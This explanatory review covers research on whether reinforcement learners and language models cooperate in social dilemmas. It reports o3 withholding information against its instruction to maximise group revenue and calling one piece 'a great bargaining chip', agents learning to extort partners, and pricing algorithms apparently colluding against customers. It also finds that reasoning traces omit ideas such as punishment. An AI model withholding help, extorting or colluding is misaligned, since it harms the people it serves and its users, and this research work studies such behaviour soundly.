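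The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how soon the formula applies. When agents learned slowly and explored rarely, even after 200 million rounds the results could still depend on their initial estimates. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore ran their main test only with learning and exploration rates of 10 to 20 percent.

Over a wider range, the learning rate does seem to matter. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations with an exploration rate of 1 percent. Cooperation was high when agents learned slowly and were patient. Slow learners that cared little about the future still cooperated, but less, and defection took over in the other settings. A slow learner gives little weight to any single payoff, so one bad round is less likely to make it abandon cooperation.

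*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can, under broad conditions, learn win-stay, lose-shift rather than constant defection. The proof covers self-play, in which the learner faces a copy of itself and both sides change together, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for two separately trained agents.

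More information about others doesn't always help learners cooperate. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed agents on a grid and let each see how many of its neighbours had cooperated. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours and declined as the number rose beyond that. With twelve neighbours, agents typically cooperated for only one round at a time. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, since an agent with more neighbours has more situations to learn about. But each extra neighbour is also another partner in the game, and an agent makes the same move towards all its partners. The decline may therefore also have occurred because an agent can't punish one defector without punishing everyone else.

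### When the cooperating learners are sellers

So far, cooperation has raised the total only for the agents in the game. Suppose two sellers offer 100 customers the same product, which costs $4 per unit to supply. Each seller can charge $7 or $8. Customers buy from the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge $7, each earns $150. If both charge $8, ten customers don't buy, and each seller earns $180. A seller that charges $7 while the other charges $8 gets all 100 customers and earns $300, so the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $8 is the cooperative choice.

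If both cooperate, their joint profit rises by $60. The 90 remaining customers pay $90 more in total, and the ten who stay away lose a purchase they would have made at $7. The sellers and customers together are at least $30 worse off.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied whether pricing algorithms reach such outcomes by themselves. Meylahn and Schäfer, describing this research, write that Q-learning algorithms may keep prices above the competitive level with patterns of reward and punishment that look like collusion. They add that such collusion would most likely be legal under current antitrust law.

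Later researchers questioned whether the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. In many of the simulations, exploration fades to almost nothing. An algorithm that stops experimenting too soon may keep its price high only because it never learned that undercutting is profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023), cited by Meylahn and Schäfer, identified fading exploration as a key driver of the high prices, and work by Lambin suggests that the apparent punishments may be a by-product of learning.

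Part of this objection doesn't apply to Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, in which agents never stopped exploring and cooperative strategies still dominated for some payoffs. But the simulations used a prisoner's dilemma with two moves rather than a market with many possible prices. Meylahn and Schäfer also say their result doesn't yet amount to algorithmic collusion, because one would still have to show that firms have reason to use such algorithms and are likely to do so.

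## The case that agents can learn to cooperate

A learning-aware agent, unlike an independent learner, takes into account that its moves influence what its partner learns. It still optimizes only its own reward, but two such agents often end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They may reach cooperation by first learning to exploit less aware partners. In recent experiments, even independent learners learned to cooperate when they trained with varied partners and had to work out whom they were facing.

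### Anticipating what the partner will learn

This line of research began with LOLA, a method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues presented in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let θ1 and θ2 stand for the parameters of two agents, the adjustable numbers that determine how each one plays, and let V1(θ1, θ2) be agent 1's expected total reward. An independent learner changes θ1 in whatever direction raises V1(θ1, θ2). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

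V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2)

where Δθ2 is the change that agent 2 will make in its next learning step. LOLA assumes that agent 2 is an independent learner, so this step is the one that raises agent 2's own reward.

Agent 1 can influence agent 2's learning step because that step depends on how agent 1 plays. LOLA therefore adds a second term to agent 1's ordinary update. This term is the product of how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's parameters and how much a change in agent 1's parameters would alter agent 2's learning step.

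A simplified case shows why this favours reciprocity. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability a if agent 2 cooperated in the last round, and with probability b if it defected. Over a long game, agent 2 earns an average of

1 + 2b + (2(a − b) − 1) × q

Agent 2 gains by raising q only if a − b is greater than one half, so it will learn to cooperate more only in that case.

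Suppose all three probabilities start at 0.5. An independent learner in agent 1's place would lower both a and b, with a pull of −0.5 on each, because it loses a point each time it cooperates. If agent 2 learns with a step size of 0.5, LOLA's extra term adds 2 to the pull on a and subtracts 2 from the pull on b, for totals of +1.5 and −2.5. Agent 1 therefore learns to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, much as tit-for-tat does. Once a exceeds b by more than 0.5, agent 2 begins learning to cooperate.

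Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, each reduced by 3. After training, with the 3 added back to each score, two independent learners averaged 1.02 points a round and two LOLA agents averaged 1.94, close to the 2 points of full cooperation. Over 50 training runs, the LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0 percent of the time and the independent learners 20.8 percent. These agents could calculate their expected rewards exactly. When LOLA agents had to estimate them from sampled games, they averaged 1.83 points on the same scale.

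The next table, converted in the same way, shows the results when different kinds of learner played each other. Second-order LOLA assumes that its partner uses LOLA.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| LOLA | Independent | 1.72 | 1.46 | 3.18 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 | 3.92 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | 1.86 | 1.83 | 3.69 |

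An agent earns more by switching from independent learning to LOLA, whichever of the two its partner uses, and the switch also raises the pair's total payoff. Choosing between these two ways of learning is therefore not a social dilemma. When an agent modelled its LOLA partner as a LOLA learner rather than an independent one, both payoffs fell, so agents had no incentive to compete by modelling each other more deeply. However, Foerster and colleagues tested only learners that improve in small steps, and they expect that other methods could exploit LOLA unless it is itself an equilibrium.

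LOLA also needs to know the partner's parameters, which a real opponent would rarely reveal. Foerster and colleagues examined this in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour, which earns the pair nothing on average. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 percent of the time, earning the pair 0.6 points per coin. When they had to infer the partner's parameters from its behaviour, this fell to about 60 percent, or 0.2 points per coin.

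### Extortion

When a LOLA agent met an independent learner, both gained, but the LOLA agent gained more. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player can enforce such an unequal division by itself. An extortion strategy ties the two players' average payoffs together, whatever the partner does:

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

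Here s_X is the extortioner's payoff, s_Y is the partner's, and P is the payoff for mutual defection. The extortion factor χ is greater than 1. If χ = 3, the extortioner gets three points above P for every point the partner gets above P.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an extortioner can enforce χ = 3 by cooperating with probability 0.8 after both players cooperated, 0.3 after only it cooperated, 0.5 after only its partner cooperated, and 0 after both defected.

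| Partner's behaviour | Extortioner earns | Partner earns | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Cooperates in a random half of rounds | 1.64 | 1.21 | 2.86 |
| Always cooperates | 2.29 | 1.43 | 3.71 |

The partner does best by always cooperating, even though the extortioner then defects in two of every seven rounds. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Press and Dyson use, the extortioner would get 3.73 points and the partner 1.91.

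Extortion reduces collective welfare only slightly if the partner gives in. The total is 3.71 points, compared with 4 under mutual cooperation, and it would never drop below 3.5 however large χ became. The partner's share falls much more, since its gain over mutual defection shrinks towards zero as χ rises.

Whether the partner gives in depends on how it reasons. Press and Dyson contrast a player that only adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff with one that has a theory of mind, meaning that it thinks the extortioner can also change strategy. In their simulations with χ = 5, a partner that only adjusted always ended up giving the extortioner its maximum payoff. A player with a theory of mind can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope of a better division. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game. The refusal achieves nothing if the extortioner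 has fixed its strategy and stopped monitoring the game.

If two extortioners never change and each insists on three times the other's gain, neither can gain anything, so they earn only 1 point each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) adds that an advantage based on recognising opponents would be short-lived, because the opponents would evolve to counteract it. Extortion therefore seems unlikely to lead to lasting cooperation.

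### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that extortioners can reach cooperation if they keep learning. In their set-up, an independent learner updates its parameters after each game or batch of games. A learning-aware agent plays a whole series of games before it updates, so it can see how its partner changes from one game to the next.

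Meulemans and colleagues first trained learning-aware agents against independent learners in the prisoner's dilemma. The learning-aware agents learned to extort their partners, even when they started by always defecting. Their strategies came close to Press and Dyson's formula for extortion, while random strategies did not.

The researchers then let two of these extortioners learn against each other, and both became cooperative. This may be because, as the extortion table shows, an extortioner's partner earns more by cooperating more. Each agent therefore has a reason to cooperate as it adjusts to the other's extortion. Their strategies change in the process, so the agents don't stay at 1 point each, as two fixed extortioners would.

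Cooperation also emerged when learning-aware agents trained in a group that included independent learners, but not when they trained only with one another. Without independent learners, no agent changes its strategy during a series of games, so none can discover that rewarding cooperation makes a partner cooperate more, and the group stays in mutual defection.

Once independent learners are added, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because an agent that always defects can do better by sometimes rewarding an independent learner's cooperation. Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, because a slightly different strategy teaches independent learners to cooperate sooner. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved away from it but still cooperated fully with one another.

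The same approach worked with neural networks that had to infer what kind of partner they faced. The networks played series of 20 games with 10 rounds each, and three quarters of their partners were independent learners. But when Meulemans and colleagues instead trained the networks with M-FOS, an earlier method for shaping a partner's learning, the whole group fell into defection. Each independent learner updated on 16 parallel games at once, so a single move had little effect on what it learned. M-FOS gave the current game too much weight relative to a move's small effect on later games.

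The researchers also used CleanUp-lite, a game on a grid of 20 squares. Two agents collect apples, which grow more slowly as a river gets dirtier and stop growing once the river has three patches of dirt. An agent can clean the river or leave that to the other, and it can freeze the other for five steps. After training in a mixed group, learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained with the other methods. Against independent learners, they left most of the cleaning to their partners.

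### Looking too far ahead

Meulemans and colleagues also explain why LOLA leads to cooperation without a mixed group. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking one learning step from the partner's actual parameters. The simulated partner learns, so the agent can influence it, but after one step it still plays much like the real partner, which may be an extortioner. The agent therefore learns both to influence its partner and to respond to the partner's influence.

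If this explanation is right, looking many steps ahead should hurt performance, because the imagined partner will have drifted far from the real one. In the experiments, LOLA agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while those that looked 20 steps ahead earned little. The far-sighted agents did badly together because each was trying to extort the other, not because they had simply learned to defect. When Meulemans and colleagues paired one of these agents' final strategies with a new independent learner, it extorted the learner into cooperating.

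Looking further ahead thus lowered collective welfare, but only because each agent planned as if its partner would adapt like an independent learner, when the partner was actually planning in the same way. Adding an ordinary learning term, which responds to how the partner actually plays, improved the results.

### Cooperation without assumptions about how the partner learns

LOLA assumes a particular learning rule for the partner, while Meulemans and colleagues needed some agents to update quickly and others slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) needed neither in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are small neural networks that choose each move using all previous rounds of the game as input, so they can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their parameters. This is called in-context learning, and language models do it when they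 use information from a prompt.

Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, which consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent received no label showing which kind of partner it had.

Most of these fixed partners gave the agent little reason to cooperate. In the simplified case above, the agent gains from cooperating only if doing so raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than one half. Among partners that react only to the agent's last move, with their chances of cooperating after cooperation and after defection each drawn at random, one in eight meets this condition. An agent therefore had to find out how its partner responded before it could choose well.

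Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. One, A2C, is a standard method for independent learners. In the other, which the researchers call predictive policy improvement, a network learns to predict how a game will continue. The agent simulates 15 rounds ahead and shifts towards the move with the higher predicted reward. Over ten runs with different random starting conditions, agents trained with either method came to cooperate with one another.

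The researchers then tested the proposed mechanism in stages. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify each one and find the best reply during the game. Next, they froze this agent's parameters and trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort the first. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the extortioner earned about 1.9 points a round if both agents had trained with the predictive method and about 2.25 if both had used A2C.

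Finally, pairs of extortioners trained against each other. Pairs using the predictive method became cooperative, while those using A2C moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection because training was unstable. The A2C evidence for this last stage is therefore weaker than the evidence that mixed training leads to cooperation.

### How a label ended cooperation

Weis and colleagues repeated the main experiment with one change. At the start of each game, the agent received either its fixed partner's exact probabilities or a sign that it was facing another learning agent. With this information, learning agents ended up defecting against one another, which cut their earnings roughly in half.

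According to the researchers, the label removed the need to learn about a partner during the game. An agent that does not adapt to its partner cannot be extorted, and without extortion the agents had no reason to stop defecting. The label should have helped against fixed strategies, because an agent could play the best reply from the first round. The loss therefore applies to games between learners.

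In another variation, agents trained only with other learning agents, without the varied fixed strategies, and also ended in mutual defection. Memory of the whole game was therefore not enough for cooperation. The agents also needed to train with varied partners without being told in advance which one they faced.

A simpler explanation than extortion would also fit both failures. Some fixed strategies reward cooperation, so an agent may learn from them to reciprocate cooperation. It might then carry this habit into games with other learners, unless labels let it treat the two kinds of partner differently. Without fixed strategies, it would never acquire the habit. The staged experiment shows that extortion can turn into cooperation, but not that it did so in the main experiment. However, early in the main training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more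 later in it, which supports the extortion explanation.

Doubt about a partner also supports cooperation in the model of Kreps and colleagues. Hiding intelligence scores supported cooperation in the experiment by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, but for a different reason.

### How far the results reach

All the experiments described so far involved two players at a time. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player whose partner responds by cooperating gains twice what it loses by cooperating itself. In Li and Shirado's four-player game, one partner's contribution in response only makes up for what the player loses by contributing, so at least two of the three partners must respond for the player to gain overall. In the seven-player game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, without sanctions, at least four of the other six must respond.

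A single learning-aware agent would therefore find it much harder to teach a group to cooperate than to teach one partner. But some methods do work with more than two agents, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment as one of them. A later section covers the use of Advantage Alignment with language models.

Cooperation may also depend on the size of the networks. Weis and colleagues gave every game exactly 100 rounds and say that this is long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A larger network might learn to recognise the last round and defect in it, and defection could then spread back to earlier rounds. If so, some of the cooperation would depend on the networks' limited ability, as it does in Neyman's theory of players with limited memory. Weis and colleagues also searched for good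 A2C training settings and reported the best ones, so cooperation may be less dependable with other settings.

The researchers also chose the mix of training partners. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to large language models, which already adapt in context and train on varied material. But their experiments did not include language models, and training on varied text differs from playing thousands of games against partners whose responses affect one's reward.

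In another recent method, the designers chose the agent's training rewards as well as its partners. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to decide how an agent should change its strategy after each match, using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. The resulting agent had the highest average score in a tournament across several games, including when each entrant played against itself. In its initial training, 40 percent of matches were against a copy of itself and 40 percent against independent learners. In the matches against a copy, each agent's reward was the average of their two payoffs, so neither could gain at the other's expense. The agent's high score against itself is therefore weak evidence that purely self-interested agents would learn to cooperate.

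Even where these methods work as intended, agents that only adapt can end up with a poor share. When the A2C extortioner earned 2.25 points a round, its partner could earn at most 1.5 under the game's payoffs. The partner may still be better off than under mutual defection. In CleanUp-lite, independent learners earned more with the learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues than with agents trained by the other methods, although the independent learners did more of the cleaning. To get a fairer division, an extorted agent would have to accept a lower payoff for a while in the hope that the extortioner changes its strategy. An agent that only adjusts towards higher immediate earnings has no reason to try this.

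## Is reasoning the cause, or training?

The researchers who trained the small learning agents in the last two sections knew exactly how they had trained each one, but outsiders know far less about how commercial language models are trained. To make a reasoning model, a developer trains a language model further, and may change its data, size and rules of conduct at the same time. If o1 cooperates less than GPT-4o, the cause may be the reasoning before each answer or anything else that OpenAI changed.

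Deliberation can matter even without training to reason, since GPT-4o contributed less when Li and Shirado made it write out its steps. When they compared models with reasoning switched off and on, Qwen3-30B stopped cooperating with it on, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed. The effect of reasoning therefore seems to depend on the model.

### Twenty-five models in the same games

Affonso had 25 models play 38 games in a total of 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and games about a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a crowded bar. The prompts labelled the options with random letters and listed them in random order, so a preference for the first option can't explain the results, though it might explain Li and Shirado's.

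Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. But more cooperation doesn't always mean higher welfare. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each, while a lone defector earns 7 and its partner earns nothing. The pair would therefore earn more by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating.

Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size or reasoning ability does. On a simple average of their rates, Anthropic's six models cooperated 60 percent of the time, Google's six 35 percent and OpenAI's eight 30 percent. But Affonso supports the conclusion with averages for each developer rather than a statistical test, and the pattern is weaker than it sounds. The developer accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in the 25 rates, but it would account for 25 percent on average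 even if the models were shuffled at random among the seven developers.

One reason is that models from the same developer differ so much. Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent at OpenAI and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent at Google. The OpenAI figures come from small, cheap models, and the series moves from the Mini models to the even smaller Nano ones. Among the Minis alone, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Cooperation did not decline steadily among OpenAI's larger models, with rates of 53.7 percent for GPT-4.1, 23.0 percent for GPT-5.3 and 48.4 percent for GPT-5.4.

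Affonso also writes that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. But by the paper's own figures, defection nearly doubles and cooperation falls to an eighth of its earlier level.

Cooperation rose among Google's models from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, but in the larger models it fell from 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models are generally more capable, so these trends are evidence against a simple rule that greater capability raises or lowers cooperation. They are less useful for separating the effects of training and reasoning, because it is unclear which models were reasoning. Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, the two least cooperative models, as models without thinking but gives no reasoning setting for them. OpenAI's GPT-5 models can reason before they answer, so these two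 may have been reasoning.

The models also faced different partners. Nine of the larger ones played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial per game and strategy, while the other 16 also played one another. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's. Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after each kind of move, which allows a rough correction. With Opus's mix of partners, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51 percent of rounds after the first instead of 37 percent, closing almost half of the gap between the two models. The correction may be too large, because a partner playing tit-for-tat cooperates more with a model that cooperates.

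### The same model with thinking on and off

The most useful comparisons in Affonso's data are between the same model with and without thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without thinking and 26.5 percent with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without thinking and 39.3 percent with it. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6 against 31.0 percent, but R1 also had additional training, which could explain the difference, as with GPT-4o and o1.

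In all three pairs, thinking raised scores in games that reward planning several steps ahead. Gemini and Haiku thus planned further ahead with thinking but cooperated about as much as without it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model defects as soon as it works out the payoffs.

There are two reasons for caution. First, even without thinking, models usually wrote a visible explanation when they chose, so the comparison is between some reasoning and more reasoning. In Li and Shirado's test, a few written reasoning steps produced most of the effect on GPT-4o. Second, thinking could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. A model that looks ahead has more reason to cooperate early in a ten-round game and more reason to defect at the end, and an average over all ten rounds would hide both changes.

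### How much the game and the prompt matter

Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but in only 12.8 percent of first rounds in Affonso's games, before any partner had moved. Both studies listed the model without thinking, and the gap of more than 80 points is larger than most of the gaps between reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts. Li and Shirado always put the cooperative option first, and their players didn't know how many rounds to expect. Affonso's players knew there would be ten, and they played a wider range of games. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

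Llama-3.3-70B is just as inconsistent. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game with sanctions, it was the most generous model, giving almost 19 of its 20 tokens. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 19.9 percent of the time, and more often after a partner defected (22.2 percent) than after a partner cooperated (14.3 percent). Training may shape how a model behaves in a particular situation without giving it a general tendency to cooperate.

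A recent result for GPT-5.5 needs similar care. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a few agents in a population always defect. In the baseline without such agents, GPT-5.5 cooperated in 95.4 percent of choices over five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 cooperated about half as often in Affonso's study.

However, Chen and colleagues gave each of their 104 agents a persona taken from an earlier simulation of helpful behaviour. In a sample game, one agent explains its first move by citing its "moderate tendency to help others". The example doesn't identify the underlying model, but it shows how a persona can give an agent a reason to cooperate apart from the payoffs. Some of GPT-5.5's cooperation may therefore have come from its assigned personas. Personas can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-4.7 cooperated only 77.9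 percent of the time in the same set-up, but this comparison doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would behave without a persona.

### Three ways to play the last round

Affonso's players knew which round was the last. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in three of the ten rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
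| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in the last round as in the one before. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time from the start. According to the research Affonso cites, people typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round.

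Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is what a selfish player should choose if it expects its partner to reciprocate. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. Against tit-for-tat, a player that defects only in round 10 scores 32 points. Always cooperating scores 30, as does defecting from round 9 onwards, and always defecting scores 14. Gemini 3 Pro evidently responded to the incentive to defect in the last round, but cooperated with willing partners until then. GPT-5 Nano, which always defected, would score less than half of the points available against tit-for-tat.

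Affonso suggests that Opus treats cooperation as valuable in itself, perhaps because Anthropic trains its models on a written set of principles. But Opus generally copied its partner's last move, cooperating 92.8 percent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 percent after defection. A player that kept copying without considering the end of the game would play round 10 the same way. Affonso accepts that the data can't distinguish these explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated only about half as often in round 10 as in round 9, so not all of Anthropic's larger models show this pattern.

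### When helping costs nothing

If reasoning models defect because they calculate their own advantage, they should have no reason to defect when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tests this with ten agents running the same model, which work together for 20 rounds. The agents start with different pieces of information from a set of 100. Each agent always has two tasks, which require four pieces each. A public list shows who holds what, and agents can request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks as often as they like.

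An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits. It neither pays nor earns anything for sending information, and it keeps its own copy. All agents are instructed in the prompt to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completes 204 tasks by always requesting, sending and submitting as soon as it can.

A group can fall short because its agents are unwilling to share or because they are bad at organising the work. To tell these apart, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system makes all the requests, the agents mainly have to decide whether to answer them. When it answers all the requests, the agents must ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

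| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The researchers conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini can do the work but withhold information. Gemini 2.5 Flash shares readily but organises its own work badly. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, but they finished near opposite ends of the table, so reasoning alone doesn't make a model withhold help.

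The evidence that o3 deliberately withheld information is fairly strong. It answered only 60.1 percent of requests, and a search of its recorded thoughts found that 39.3 percent mentioned withholding, bargaining or putting its own tasks first. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The same search found no such thoughts from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Withholding earns nothing under the payoff rules, but an agent that expects others to share only in exchange may still think it needs something to trade.

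o3-mini is a doubtful case. With nothing automated, it answered 94.6 percent of requests, and its thoughts almost never mentioned withholding. Automating the requests cut its output by about two thirds, which is odd, because a willing helper should do better when everyone asks for what they need. The agents also submitted only 60.7 percent of the tasks they had the information to finish, down from 95.4 percent. The flood of automatic requests may have overwhelmed them. GPT-5-mini's output also halved, though it had answered fewer than half of requests to begin with.

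The researchers then tried three remedies:

- **Explicit instructions** told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks at once.
- **A bonus** paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared.
- **Less information about others** meant hiding the other agents' earnings, along with public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts.

The bonus raised o3's output the most, by 191 percent, compared with 83 percent for the instructions and 22 percent for hiding information. Even with the bonus, o3 completed only 100 tasks, about half as many as the simple program. The instructions roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output, while the bonus raised it by 75 percent. The instructions also worked best for DeepSeek-R1, raising its output by 78 percent.

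The researchers interpret the instructions as a remedy for incompetence and the bonus as a remedy for unwillingness, but the instructions also told agents to share, so they addressed unwillingness too. GPT-5-mini's large gain suggests it had not taken "maximise the group's revenue" to mean answering every request. Hiding information helped GPT-4.1-mini most, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 percent. None of the remedies changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's output by more than 3 percent.

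### Whether written reasoning explains a choice

The thoughts recorded in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* are poor evidence of whether reasoning causes models to defect, because the required response format made agents list their actions, including what they would send, before writing down why. The written thoughts therefore can't have produced the actions in the same response, though they could affect later rounds, since agents could normally read their earlier thoughts.

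In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested more directly whether reasoning affects the choice. They used a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for researchers to run and inspect themselves. The model played 250 prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies, with the same payoffs as Affonso's standard version. The prompt gave a 70 percent chance of another round and showed the previous ten rounds.

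The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and measured how likely it was to cooperate if it had to choose at that point. They also asked it what kind of partner it was facing. The next table, converted from their results, compares the model's chance of cooperating before any reasoning and after all of it. It leaves out grim trigger because the best reply to that strategy changes after the first defection.

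| Partner | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 73% | 17% | Defect |
| Always defects | 66% | 6% | Defect |
| Chooses at random | 68% | 13% | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 71% | 35% | Cooperate |

Without reasoning, the model was about equally likely to cooperate with each of the four partners. Reasoning made it more selfish and, with three of them, more successful. Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made both players worse off. Once both are defecting, a player that returns to cooperation can expect 7 points over the rest of the game, compared with 3.3 if it keeps defecting.

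The written steps suggest that the model misjudged its partner. In 94.6 percent of the rounds where it failed to recognise tit-for-tat by the end of its reasoning, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier and then abandoned that answer. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a strategy that always defects. It then defected because it predicted defection, which kept both players defecting.

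These results are good evidence that the reasoning was more than a justification for a choice already made. The model typically settled on its move about 98 percent of the way through the text, usually after it had formed a view of its partner. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues removed individual sentences, the model's predictions for later text changed, sometimes strongly.

But the written reasoning also leaves things out. The researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate which words it was likely to produce later. In 70.6 percent of rounds, words about punishment were among the top 20 candidates at some point but never appeared in the written reasoning. The same was true of words about exploitation in 73.9 percent of rounds. This doesn't prove that either idea affected the model's choice. Proving that would require changing the internal activity and seeing whether the choice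 changed too.

Comparing the model's answers before and after reasoning holds the model, its training, the prompt and the record of play fixed, which avoids the main problem with comparing GPT-4o and o1. But it can't show how much reasoning changes a whole game, because the earlier rounds came from games in which the model had reasoned every time. A version that never reasoned might have kept cooperating with tit-for-tat and produced a very different record. This model had also learned to reason before answering, so the answers it was forced to give before reasoning may not resemble those of a model trained to answer at once.

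### An experiment that could separate the causes

The cleanest test would start with one model and keep a copy before training it to reason. Both versions would play the same games, sometimes answering at once and sometimes reasoning first. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 covers only two of these four conditions, the model without this training answering at once and the model with it reasoning first.

If reasoning lowers cooperation, both versions should cooperate less when they reason. If training has changed the model's goals, the trained version should cooperate less even when it answers without reasoning. Training might also change how the model uses its reasoning, in which case reasoning would lower cooperation much more in the trained version. Researchers without access to the training process could still vary the amount of reasoning in a finished model, which would show the effect of reasoning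 in that model but not how training produced it. A developer may also train a model's quick and slow modes separately, so even switching modes within one model might change more than the amount of reasoning.

The prompt would have to stay the same throughout, with no persona, a stated chance of another round and the options in random order. Each version should play complete games in every condition, so that its own choices shape the history it sees. Games against tit-for-tat would show whether it can sustain cooperation with a partner that reciprocates, and games among copies would show the effect on collective welfare. The researchers should report first moves separately, because later moves also depend on how the partner responded.

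Another condition could replace the model's reasoning with a correct payoff calculation, or with irrelevant text of the same length. If the calculation lowered cooperation and the irrelevant text did not, the drop would be due to the content of the reasoning rather than its length.

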